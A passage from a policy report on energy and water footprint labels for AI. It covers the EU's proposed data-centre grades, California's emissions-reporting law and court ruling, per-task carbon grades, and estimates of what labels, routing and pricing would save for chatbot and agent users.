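The EU's plan for data centres is much further along. A revised draft regulation of 2 July 2026 would give each large data centre two grades from A to G, one for energy and one for water. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that the regulation would apply to sites whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, except those that support defence or civil protection. Operators must already report data to a European database, which would automatically generate the labels and publish them. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and each would be valid for a year. In July the draft still needed approval from member states and the European Parliament.

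The energy grade is based on power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity used for computing. The water grade is based on the litres of fresh water the site takes in per kilowatt-hour of computing.

| | Grade A | Grade G |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio | 1.15 or less | above 1.90 |
| Water per kWh of computing | 0.10 litres or less | above 1.00 litre |

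Under the current draft, a European data centre that matched Google's worldwide averages, an energy ratio of 1.09 and 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, would get an A for energy and a G for water. Google's water figure covers only what it consumes, while the draft counts all the fresh water taken in, which is at least as much. The March draft counted only drinking water, so an operator that cools its servers with river water could have got a better grade.

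These grades rate the building, not the computing inside it. A query that needs 5 Wh of computing uses 5.5 Wh in total in a data centre with a ratio of 1.1, which gets an A. A query that needs 0.2 Wh of computing uses 0.4 Wh in a data centre with a ratio of 2, which gets a G. Improving a building from the edge of G to the edge of A cuts the total energy for the same computing by about 39%, but in the pilot by Patkar and colleagues the largest and smallest models differed almost 14-fold.

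The likely readers of these labels are investors, companies that rent computing and public bodies that buy digital services, rather than chatbot users, who rarely know which data centre handles their queries. Linklaters expects governments to use the grades in procurement and lenders to use them in green finance, although the draft sets no minimum performance standard.

### California's company reports

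California's Senate Bill 253 (SB 253), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2023, covers whole companies, including their activities outside the state. It applies to public and private companies that do business in California and have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. About 2,500 firms qualify, including the large AI companies, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

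The law divides emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from things a company owns or controls, such as its vehicles or gas turbines. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected to the business, from those of the factories that make its chips to those of customers using its products.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 August 2026. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the scheme, moved the deadline to 10 November, according to O'Melveny's *California Greenhouse Gas Reporting Update* (2026). Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

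On 9 November, the day before the deadline, a federal appeals court allowed the Scope 1 and 2 reports to go ahead but blocked the Scope 3 requirement. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the decision a partial victory for the business groups that had sued. The court also blocked a second law, SB 261, which would have required companies with revenue above $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

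The dispute is about free speech, because the US constitution limits a government's power to make companies publish information. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the judges ruled differently on different emissions. They treated a company's report of its own emissions as commercial speech, so California needed a substantial interest and a rule that directly advanced it. They accepted two interests, giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions. They rejected a third, preventing misleading green claims, because California hadn't shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

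The judges applied a much stricter test to Scope 3 reports because these describe what other companies do. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers or estimate it from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that reporting these emissions reduces them.

An American law requiring per-query figures would probably face a similar legal challenge. A company that measures the electricity of its own servers could produce something like a Scope 2 figure, which the judges were willing to accept. A company that rents its servers and estimates the rest from averages would find that harder, and a state would be in a weaker position if it tried to make the company publish the estimate. The evidence on labels could then matter in court, since the state might have to show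 that the figures do some good.

The court decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues, and it asked the lower court whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. Morrison Foerster thinks that if it can't, California would probably lose the power to enforce any of the law. But WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) advised that the duty to report this year was unchanged.

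### Did OpenAI and Anthropic report?

There is no public sign yet that Anthropic or OpenAI filed an emissions report by the deadline. In August, neither company had ever disclosed its emissions, and both were preparing to report. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, reported that Anthropic had hired the carbon-accounting firm Watershed and that OpenAI was working with its data-centre partners. The day after the deadline, the climate campaigner Joshi (2026) wrote in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that Anthropic had never disclosed any energy or emissions data. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI's impact on climate change* (2026), broadcast on 27 November, gave no figures from either company. The companies may have filed reports that nobody has yet publicised.

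Those reports might still leave out most of the relevant emissions. Both companies rent much of their computing from others, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, so Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the companies could class emissions from rented data centres as Scope 3. In August, that looked like a way to delay reporting those emissions for a year. Since the November ruling, it could keep them out of the companies' California reports indefinitely.

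Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) uses Anthropic's contracts to estimate that powering its American sites could cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of emissions in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta together reported about 33 million tonnes from purchased energy in the latest year, before any credit for clean-energy purchases. The Anthropic estimate assumes that the planned data centres open on time and that gas and coal plants supply nearly all the extra electricity. Joshi puts the figure for Anthropic's upcoming projects at nearly 20 million tonnes a year. Both projections come from critics of the industry, and a proper report from Anthropic would be a good way to check them.

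If a company that rents servers doesn't report their emissions, the servers' owner may have to. But Amazon's report would combine the electricity for Anthropic's models with the electricity for film streaming, online shops and everything else on its servers. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that most, if not all, of the industry's reports had no separate line for AI. Readers can't calculate a per-query figure from such a total, because they don't know how much of the electricity went to AI, how much of that went to training, or how many queries the rest powered.

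The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would go further, requiring both companies to report all their emissions, including Scope 3, by 2029. But the EU has already narrowed and delayed the directive, and could do so again.

### Why the lightest model isn't always the greenest

If the Commission does find a legal basis for an AI label, it will have to decide what the label should grade. Refrigerators are comparatively easy because any working one keeps food cold. AI models differ in whether they can do the job at all, and a failed attempt uses energy too. A fairer measure would count every attempt:

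energy per completed task = energy used by all attempts ÷ number of tasks completed

The table gives invented figures for a small and a large model. It assumes that users notice every failure and keep trying, and that each attempt uses the same energy and has the same chance of success.

| | Energy per attempt | Success rate | Energy per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy question | 0.2 Wh | 95% | 0.21 Wh |
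| Large model, easy question | 1 Wh | 100% | 1 Wh |
| Small model, hard question | 0.2 Wh | 10% | 2 Wh |
| Large model, hard question | 1 Wh | 80% | 1.25 Wh |

A label based on energy per attempt would always favour the small model. For hard questions, that would be bad advice even if the user didn't have to read nine failed answers.

Failed runs may use more energy than this simple version assumes. Qu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Right Model, Right Task*, cite tests of an openly available coding model on real software bugs, in which unsuccessful runs used more than twice as much energy on average as successful ones. An agent that can't find a bug may keep looking for a long time. If a successful run uses 1 Wh, a failed run uses 2 Wh and half of all runs fail, each fixed bug takes 3 Wh on average, three times the energy of the successful run alone.

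### Carbon grades per completed task

Qu and colleagues propose a carbon label for AI models that includes a quality test. An assessor would choose a type of task, such as writing, coding or mathematics, and define four levels of difficulty, each with its own pass mark. Only models that pass a level would get a grade for it, from A to G, based on their expected emissions per completed task. Those emissions would include the ones from failures, retries and any handover to a stronger model.

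The grade would also depend on the power grid where the model runs, so one model could get a B in one region and an E in another. With three types of task and four levels, it could have as many as 12 grades in each region. Few people would consult such a table before asking for a recipe, and they would need to know how difficult their question was. Software that chooses a model automatically could make better use of the grades, and users could see a single summary.

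To show what good matching could achieve, the researchers modelled the annual emissions from generative AI under 2025 conditions, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

| How each task gets its model | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Highest-performing model preferred | 100.8 |
| Estimated current use | 47.0 |
| Most energy-efficient model tried first | 30.2 |
| Lowest-energy model that meets the required level | 16.9 |

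Matching every task to a suitable model would cut emissions from 47.0 to 16.9 million tonnes, or by 64%. That is a far bigger saving than any label in a real shop, canteen or home has produced, and a label would achieve it only if it led people to use a suitable model for every task. If people followed the label for only a tenth of AI use, measured by emissions, and saved the average proportion, the cut would be about 6%.

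The model's estimate of current use is also shaky. It is based on each AI model's share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send work to many companies' models. Someone planning a holiday in ChatGPT probably has different needs from these developers. The researchers also assumed that the models people use reflect how difficult their tasks are. If 30% of tokens went to top-level models, for example, they would assume that about 30% of the work needed that level.

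Under that assumption, a person who asks the most powerful model for the capital of Peru counts as having a difficult question, which hides the mistake the label is meant to correct. The modelled saving seems to come from choosing a lower-energy model at the same level. If many people use powerful models for easy questions, the saving could be larger than 64%. It could be smaller if the benchmarks used to sort the models miss differences in quality that people care about, or if the energy figures for closed models are wrong. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the assumed task requirements and the available energy data, and they present the levels and grades as illustrations.

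They also warn that cutting emissions per task may not reduce total emissions, because efficiency can increase demand. After a 64% cut per task, AI use would have to grow to about 2.8 times its previous level to cancel the savings.

Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, which rates models from one to five stars, is much simpler. Its testers run models on the same type of chip, give them the same 1,000 queries for each kind of task and measure the chips' energy use. The stars reflect only energy use, so a model scores the same for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length. But the scheme already exists, and buyers can understand it at a glance. No assessor has yet set the pass marks that Qu and colleagues' label would need.

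Their own figures partly support the simpler approach. Trying the most energy-efficient model first, and moving to a stronger one after at most two failures, cut emissions from 47.0 to 30.2 million tonnes, which is 56% of the saving from perfect matching. This depends on somebody noticing the failures, which is easier for code that won't run than for a plausible but wrong answer about history. Printing the model's success rate next to its stars would be a reasonable compromise. Either kind of label would need regular updates, as appliance labels did, and someone other than the developers would need to check the results.

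### When companies had to report

Disclosure could change how the companies publishing the data behave, even if users ignored every grade. Mary Nichols, a former head of the California Air Resources Board, told Marketplace that the hope is for public data to pressure companies "into cleaning up". Studies of industrial companies suggest that disclosure can have this effect.

From 2013, Britain required companies listed on the stock exchange to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Downar and co-authors compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe that did not have to do so. Emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The researchers could measure emissions before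 and after the rule because the companies' large plants already had to report them for the EU's carbon market. The rule therefore took much of its information from existing reports and put it in a document that investors and directors read.

The comparison wasn't randomized, and other things changed in Britain at about the same time. That year, for instance, the government introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations. A separate result from another country makes the British figure less likely to be a coincidence.

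Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) examined a federal programme that requires large American industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. Facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Tomar's evidence suggests that managers compared their own facility with similar ones, much as home energy reports let households compare themselves with their neighbours, and found that they could do better. Companies' worries about future climate laws also seem to have motivated the comparison.

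This mechanism needs comparable figures. A cement plant manager can compare the plant's figures with those of another cement plant, but an engineer at Anthropic would learn little from Amazon's total emissions. By that standard, the EU's data-centre grades are better designed than California's reports, because every site would report the same two ratios. Grades for completed tasks would be better still, because they would cover the models as well as the buildings.

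AI companies also differ from the ones in these studies. Most are growing very fast, so an 8% reduction compared with what would otherwise have happened could easily be hidden by a large overall increase. Rented data centres make it harder to say who is responsible. Investors, who may have provided some of the pressure in Britain, now care less about the subject, at least in the United States. Raimonde and Maxwell report that funds with an environmental or social focus took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which runs gas turbines at its data centres near Memphis, hardly mentioned environmental concerns when it sold shares to the public in 2026, and the sale doesn't seem to have suffered.

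Business customers might apply more pressure than investors. Luccioni told Raimonde and Maxwell that many people want to take sustainability into account when they choose AI, "but then they're just flying blind." A bank that buys a million answers a day has more reason to compare suppliers than someone asking about a recipe, and more influence over them. Restaurants changed what they offered under calorie rules even though their customers ordered only slightly less, and AI companies could likewise change their products to suit a few large buyers.

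### The charge of symbolic policy

Critics worry that labels that save very little take the place of stronger measures, because a government that has ordered a label can say it has dealt with the problem.

In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested whether hearing about a nudge changes support for a carbon tax. The nudge would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. They ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, and found that fewer people supported the tax when they also heard about the nudge. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving climate change without much cost.

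The effect went away when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, and people still liked the nudge. A government that introduces a footprint label could therefore publish the expected saving alongside it, even if the saving is small.

These experiments are only distantly related to AI policy, though. Participants gave their opinions on proposals in a survey, and no government dropped a real tax as a result. A default electricity plan could also seem like a real solution, since it would change the power supply of every household that didn't opt out. A footprint label in grey text under a chatbot's answer might not seem like one. It could even have the opposite effect by reminding people of the issue several times a day. No experiment seems to have tested whether footprint labels change support for stronger rules on AI, and one would be fairly cheap to run.

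Supporters of disclosure can reply that stronger rules need data, because a government can't set a sensible limit on energy per task, or charge more for wasteful computing, without knowing how much energy the tasks use. The European Commission makes a similar case for its data-centre grades, which are meant to inform better policy and help buyers choose more sustainable services (*Rating scheme for data centres in the EU*, 2026). The draft regulation requires the Commission to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and to consider adding measures of the equipment's own performance and independent checks of the data.

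The reply is convincing for reports to regulators, but less so for labels aimed at users. Officials could collect detailed energy data under the AI Act without any chatbot showing users a figure. If chatbots did show one under every answer, officials could still learn almost nothing from it about total use, where the electricity came from or how much went to training. Reports and labels overlap mainly in needing an agreed way to measure, which a limit would also need.

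Tomar's findings also make it harder to treat disclosure as a replacement for regulation. If factories cut their emissions partly because they expected stricter laws, the threat of those laws made reporting more effective. When the judges blocked California's climate-risk reports, they named direct regulation of emissions as one of the state's alternatives. A legislature could limit data-centre emissions directly without raising the free-speech problem that stopped those reports.

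## What the earlier results imply for AI use

The case for adding a footprint label to direct regulation depends partly on how much energy and water the label would save. Nobody has measured this in a popular chatbot, but the earlier cases suggest a plausible range, which can be converted into kilowatt-hours and litres. The saving from ordinary chat is tiny even if people respond unusually strongly, but it could be more than 200 times as large for someone who runs agents all day.

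### How AI use compares with the earlier cases

| | Who bears the cost | How often people choose | Close substitute | Peers shown | Typical effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy reports | household | many times a day | using less | yes | 0.7% to 2% less electricity | years, after repeated letters |
| Whole-home displays | household | many times a day | using less | rarely | 2% to 3% less energy | at least three years |
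| Shower meters at home | household | daily | shorter shower | no | 22% less energy per shower | at least two months |
| Shower meters in hotels | hotel | daily | shorter shower | no | 11% less energy per shower | unknown |
| Running costs of bulbs, heaters and cars | buyer | every few years | yes, often dearer | no | none detected in real purchases | does not apply |
| Calorie counts | diner | daily | yes | no | 2% fewer calories | two years in one chain |
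| Carbon labels on meals | everyone | daily | yes | no | 0.6% to 5% lower emissions | at least several weeks |
| Chatbots | provider | many times a day | often, a lighter model | not so far | unknown | unknown |

Like the hotel guests, chatbot users aren't billed for the energy they use. They pay a flat subscription or nothing, and BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that more than 500 million people use ChatGPT's free plan each week. The hotel guests cut their energy use anyway, so the lack of a bill doesn't rule out a response to energy figures.

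However, skipping a query means losing the answer, which is usually a greater loss than a guest leaving the shower 20 seconds early. If an answer saves one minute for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, it is worth about 33 cents. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for Google's median prompt costs less than 0.004 cents, so the answer is worth more than 9,000 times as much. A label is most likely to discourage queries that people barely value, such as a message that only thanks the chatbot.

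A lighter model is a better substitute than no answer, but only if the user can choose it. When a service selects the model automatically, users can't act on an energy grade in the menu. Other AI features run without a query, such as search summaries that nobody requested and coding tools that suggest the next line as a programmer types. Garland and Heneghan point out that GitHub's usage data for its Copilot assistant separate the prompts people submit from other events in which the tool generates code. A label under each answer would not cover those other events.

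The chatbot experiments also left out comparisons with other users, which seem to have helped home energy reports and water bills work. Patkar and colleagues excluded these comparisons from their prototype because including them would have required extra infrastructure and raised privacy concerns. A large provider already stores the necessary records, so it could fairly easily show people an anonymous median.

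Frequent use gives people many chances to act on a label, but also to tire of it. It seems reasonable to expect a 1% to 2% reduction in use, with the hotel result as an optimistic case. A grade might have more influence on which model people choose, but the only large effect so far comes from an experiment in which a bad answer had no consequences for participants.

### What one chatbot user would save

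The saving depends on four quantities:

saving = queries × energy per query × share of use the label can affect × response

The share covers only use where someone sees a label and can act on it. It shouldn't be reduced further for people who ignore the label, because the average effects in the table already include people who threw away their letters or ignored the meter.

Someone who sends 50 median Gemini prompts a day uses about 4.4 kWh of electricity and 4.7 litres of water a year:

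50 × 0.24 Wh × 365 ≈ 4,380 Wh

50 × 0.26 mL × 365 ≈ 4,750 mL

That is less electricity than two of the showers in the Swiss household study used, and about as much water as 25 seconds of one. If every answer carries a label, the share is 100%, and a 2% reduction would save 0.09 kWh and 95 mL a year. The hotel guests' 11.4% reduction would save 0.5 kWh and 540 mL. An American household that received Opower's letters saved 0.62 kWh in a day, more than this user would save in a year with the larger reduction.

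Using Garland and Heneghan's mean of about 0.8 Wh instead of the median gives 14.5 kWh of electricity for the year and savings of 0.3 and 1.7 kWh from the two responses. Those are still small amounts for a home.

For a switch to a smaller model, the response is:

response = share of energy moved × (1 − 1 ÷ energy ratio)

If a user moves queries that account for half of their energy use to a model that needs a tenth as much, their energy use falls by 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. That saves 2 kWh a year for the person sending median prompts. Moving queries that account for only 5% saves 0.2 kWh. Both figures assume that the smaller model's answers are the same length and good enough that the user doesn't have to ask again. The person's median prompts may already go to a small model, which would leave less to save.

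Shortening the question is a less dependable way to save energy. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) tested software that removes words from prompts before a model reads them. When the software cut prompts to 30% of their original length, answers from one DeepSeek model grew from 21 to 798 tokens on average, and their energy use, which Johnson estimated rather than measured, rose more than 20-fold. GPT-4o mini gave mixed results. A person writing concisely would probably do less damage than software deleting words. But the two models' estimated energy use differed 17-fold before any shortening, so choosing the lower-energy model would save far more than shortening the question reliably could.

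### What a heavy user of agents would save

Agents make the calculation much less predictable. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The engineer's 42 sessions used almost a billion tokens, counting a token again each time the model reread it.

The model rereads earlier text because the agent resends the conversation each time it uses a tool. The provider caches the results of earlier processing, so the model doesn't have to process all the old text from scratch. But it still has to use those cached results for every new token it writes. In these sessions, the model read about 260 cached tokens for each one it wrote.

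Counting only written tokens gives an estimate of 43 kWh for the engineer's use over a 220-day working year. Including the cached reading raises the estimate to 1,070 kWh, about 10% of an average American household's annual electricity use. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for such long conversations, and Vartziotis and colleagues say their higher estimates are at or towards the high end of what is plausible.

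The table gives the yearly saving for each type of user. The last column shows the result if the queries that account for half of a user's energy use move to a model that needs a tenth as much energy.

| User | Yearly electricity | 2% response | 11.4% response | Lighter model for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 median prompts a day | 4.4 kWh | 0.09 kWh | 0.5 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Agent user, lower estimate | 43 kWh | 0.9 kWh | 4.9 kWh | 19 kWh |
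| Agent user, higher estimate | 1,070 kWh | 21 kWh | 122 kWh | 480 kWh |

By the higher estimate, a 2% cut by the engineer saves as much energy as the chatbot user would save by giving up AI for almost five years. At Google's ratio of water to electricity, it also saves about 23 litres of water. The tenfold difference between models in the last column is realistic, since Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that Opus, Anthropic's largest model in the study, would have needed 10.2 times as much energy as Haiku, the smallest, for the same tokens. However, a smaller model might need more attempts, and the engineer already used a mixture of models.

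If the engineer had started a new session for every task, the agent would have carried less old text, and the higher estimate would have fallen by up to 61%. The reduction could be smaller, since a fresh session can lose information that the agent then has to find again. The lower estimate wouldn't have changed, because its method ignores what the model reads. A label based on that method would encourage people to ask for shorter answers but give them no reason to clear an old conversation.

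### Scaling up to more than a billion users

The latest official figure for ChatGPT's daily messages is from mid-2025, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the figure at about 2.5 billion, from more than 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers use up to September 2026 but gives shares and rankings rather than a total.

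OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026, in Chinese). If each user still sent as many messages as in mid-2025, the daily total would be about 4.3 billion. The next table uses both volumes, each with Altman's average of 0.34 Wh and with the higher modelled mean, and assumes that every message carries a label.

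| Messages a day | Energy each | Yearly total | 2% response | 11.4% response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.34 Wh | 0.31 TWh | 6 GWh | 35 GWh |
| 4.3 billion | 0.34 Wh | 0.53 TWh | 11 GWh | 61 GWh |
| 4.3 billion | 0.8 Wh | 1.26 TWh | 25 GWh | 143 GWh |

A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485,000 GWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. At that rate, they use 25 GWh in 27 minutes and 143 GWh in just over two and a half hours. The largest saving in the table, 143 GWh, is only 0.03% of their yearly electricity use.

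The saving is so small because text chat is a small part of the total. The bottom row suggests that if everyone stopped sending ChatGPT messages, the saving would be about 0.3%. Similarly, the IEA estimates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) adds that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

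More of the growth comes from tasks such as agentic work, reasoning and video, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. The IT之家 report says that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, have more than 35 million weekly users. If the average user consumes a tenth as much energy as the engineer, which is a guess, together they would use 0.15 to 3.7 TWh a year, and a 2% response would save 3 to 75 GWh. The upper figure is three times the largest saving a 2% response would produce among all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, which is why energy labels for agents deserve more attention than labels for simple text queries such as recipes.

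The share of use that a label can affect may also shrink. In Garland and Heneghan's model of a university, ordinary conversations account for about 87% of AI electricity today but only 20% in the heavy-use scenario for 2030. If labels reduced the electricity used by conversations by 2%, the university's total AI electricity would fall by 1.7% today and 0.4% in that scenario. Labeling agent tasks as well would restore some of the effect, but many of those tasks might start automatically, with nobody there to see the label.

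### Why an accurate figure could increase use

These calculations assume that people respond to a label by using AI less. Some might use it more, because the figure for a typical question is lower than they expected. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie compares ten simple questions to about ten seconds of microwaving. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 50 median prompts a day for a year use 66 cents' worth of electricity. Someone who had been limiting their use out of concern for the environment could reasonably conclude that there was no need.

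Even a small group of relieved users could cancel out the savings from everyone else. In the survey by Patkar and colleagues, 17 of the 77 people overestimated the energy in a ChatGPT query and 41 underestimated it. Suppose an accurate label led the first group to use AI 5% more and the second group to use it 2% less:

(17 ÷ 77 × 5%) − (41 ÷ 77 × 2%) ≈ 0%

The two responses are invented, and the calculation assumes that both groups used AI equally to begin with. But they show why the direction of the average effect isn't obvious, even when more people guessed too low than too high. A trial would need to record people's beliefs beforehand and check whether those who had guessed too high then used AI more.

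If the figures led people to use AI more, that wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. When a false belief stops someone from getting a useful answer, correcting it helps them and does very little environmental harm. Advocates who support labels because they think users have a right to know should accept that result. Those who mainly want less AI use may prefer a label that makes the footprint seem larger, such as a yearly total for all users.

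### Attention and guilt without new information

The best reply to this argument is that labels can work by drawing attention, even when they don't correct a belief. The carbon labels on meals and the plant icons in chatbots both seem to have worked largely in this way. A person who knows that a query uses little energy may still skip a pointless one after seeing a reminder.

Guilt might also work when the number is tiny, particularly if the label doesn't show how tiny it is. A red F shows that a model is worse than the alternatives, but not that the difference might be a fraction of a watt-hour. But the students who tried GPTFootprint felt guilty and mostly kept asking questions, so guilt can make people feel worse without saving anything.

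For ordinary chat, very little guilt or annoyance from a label is enough to outweigh its climate benefit. With the location-based carbon factor, 50 median prompts a day cause about 1.7 kg of emissions a year. A 2% reduction would avoid 34 grams of that, worth about 0.4 euro cents at €120 a tonne, the carbon price that had the same effect as the labels in Bonn. A label that annoys its reader by more than half a cent's worth a year would therefore do more harm than good, unless people also value the information. Many people seem to like carbon labels on food, and making the AI figures optional would spare those who don't want them.

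The balance between interrupting users and saving energy is different for an agent. Before a long task, the user could see a message that a lighter model would probably do the job with a tenth of the energy. This would interrupt the user only once, when there was a substantial amount of energy to save.

### Efficient defaults and automatic routing

A company can often save more energy by changing its product than by asking people to change their habits. If a chatbot starts each conversation with a light model and lets users choose a heavier one, people who never open the menu save energy too. Klesel and Messer suggest this default.

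Defaults matter for agents too. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared simple and more complex set-ups on software tasks and found that energy use generally rose with complexity. The multi-agent set-up did not use the least energy in any of the 15 combinations of task and hardware, but it had the best average results for finding security flaws. A sensible default might therefore use one model call where that is enough and add agents only for work that benefits from them.

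Automatic routing chooses a model for each task. In the modelling behind the proposed carbon grades, matching every task to a suitable model cut emissions by 64%, although real routing software would make mistakes. Vartziotis and colleagues recommend sending routine steps, such as exploring a collection of code, to small models. Most of the steps that the engineer's main agent delegated to helper agents already ran on Haiku, a small model.

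Providers have their own reason to do this, because computing costs them money, but users may leave if they go too far and the answers get worse. Disclosure could help even if it doesn't change users' behaviour. If companies published their average energy per completed task, buyers could see whether a router had saved energy or merely produced more failed attempts.

### Usage-based prices

Charging for electricity alone would hardly affect ordinary chat. Someone who sent 50 median prompts a day would pay 66 cents a year and save about a cent by cutting back 2%. At the same electricity price, the engineer would pay $6 to $160 a year, which might justify some effort to cut back at the upper end.

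A price per token can be much higher than the cost of the energy because it also covers chips, buildings and staff. Developers who connect their software directly to a model already pay per token. Vartziotis and colleagues took their token counts from such billing records, which list new input, cached input and output separately. Those records could be a rough guide to energy use if the prices of the three differed in line with their energy use.

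Hundreds of millions of people use free plans, and extending per-token prices to everyone could stop some of them from using AI for tutoring or help with official letters, even if the charge were small. A milder option is a usage allowance that heavier models use up faster. People who choose a light model to make their allowance last would save energy even if they didn't care about energy use.

Prices and labels could also strengthen each other. In Connecticut, households responded more strongly to a price rise if they had a live display. A developer who can see both the cost and the energy of each step may find waste that doesn't show up in a monthly bill.

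### Labels for corporate buyers

A company that buys AI for thousands of employees can make one decision that affects all of them. If it employed 1,000 engineers like the one in the Claude Code study and moved half of their AI energy use to a model that needs a tenth as much, it would save 19 to 480 MWh a year. To save the same amount, between 220,000 and 5.5 million people who each send 50 median prompts a day would have to cut their AI energy use by 2%.

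Garland and Heneghan recommend that institutions ask for energy data per query or per user in their contracts with AI providers. They also suggest staff guidelines on when a lighter model is good enough. Some of the necessary reporting exists. Google's cloud business can give customers carbon figures for Gemini use through its developer service, but Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot.

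The contract should also cover location. In Garland and Heneghan's scenarios, a half-coal, half-gas supply emits about 30 times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a low-carbon one. Individual users usually can't choose where a query runs, but a large customer may be able to specify a region or pick a provider with a cleaner supply.

A label for corporate buyers can also contain more detail than a note in a chat window. A procurement team could compare energy per completed task, the share of tasks completed and the water used at each site, and ask an engineer to check the method. But buyers may collect the figures for their own sustainability reports and then choose the cheapest supplier anyway.

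### Rebound

Making a task more efficient can lead people to do more of it, which economists call rebound. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Efficiency may not have caused all of that growth, since new users and new abilities would also have increased demand.

Ordinary growth can easily hide a label's effect. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. At that pace, about nine days of growth would cancel a 2% reduction, and less than eight weeks would cancel an 11.4% reduction. This growth isn't rebound, because it would have happened without the label. A successful label would still keep use lower than it otherwise would have been, even as total use kept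 rising.

True rebound would occur if the label itself led to extra use. Someone who switches to a lighter model might get faster answers, feel less guilty and ask more questions. If the new model needs a tenth as much energy per question, that person would have to ask ten times as many questions to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely for chat. An agent could more easily increase its use tenfold, since it can try many approaches without a person typing each request.

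Rebound could also come from other customers. The IEA reports that AI companies are competing for scarce chips, memory and grid connections. When a data centre is full, a user who skips a query frees computing time that the provider can sell to someone else. Electricity use may then barely change, although more work gets done with it.

For the same reason, efficiency alone may not keep an institution's total electricity use from rising. Garland and Heneghan calculate that their university's AI would have to become almost 17 times as efficient by 2030 for the heavy-use scenario to need no more electricity than today. A limit on total electricity use or emissions would constrain growth directly, whereas a label on each query doesn't limit the number of queries.

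### Local water stress

Water needs to be considered separately because the harm depends on where and when a data centre uses it. A label would show the same 0.26 mL, about five drops, whether the water came from a full reservoir after a wet winter or from a shrinking aquifer in August.

At OpenAI's 2025 figure of 0.32 mL per query, 4.3 billion queries a day would consume about 1.4 million litres of water. That amount would be negligible if it were spread across many large cities. If it all came from one town of 5,000 people who each used 280 litres a day, it would double the town's demand, even though the figure per query would be the same.

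A 2% response would save 28,000 litres a day worldwide, but there is no reason to expect the saving to occur where water is scarce. A careful user in a dry region might be sending queries to a data centre in a rainy one, while the data centre nearby serves users elsewhere. The provider can do more by moving flexible work away from a dry site during a heatwave, or by cooling with air instead of evaporating water. But air cooling can use more electricity, so some of the water use may move to power stations in another district.

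The EU's proposed water grade for data centres has the same gap, because two sites that take in 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour would have the same ratio even if only one was in a drought. Residents and local officials need to know how much water a site takes on its busiest summer day, where it comes from and what share of the available supply it uses. A planning authority could use those figures to limit withdrawals or require different cooling before construction starts.
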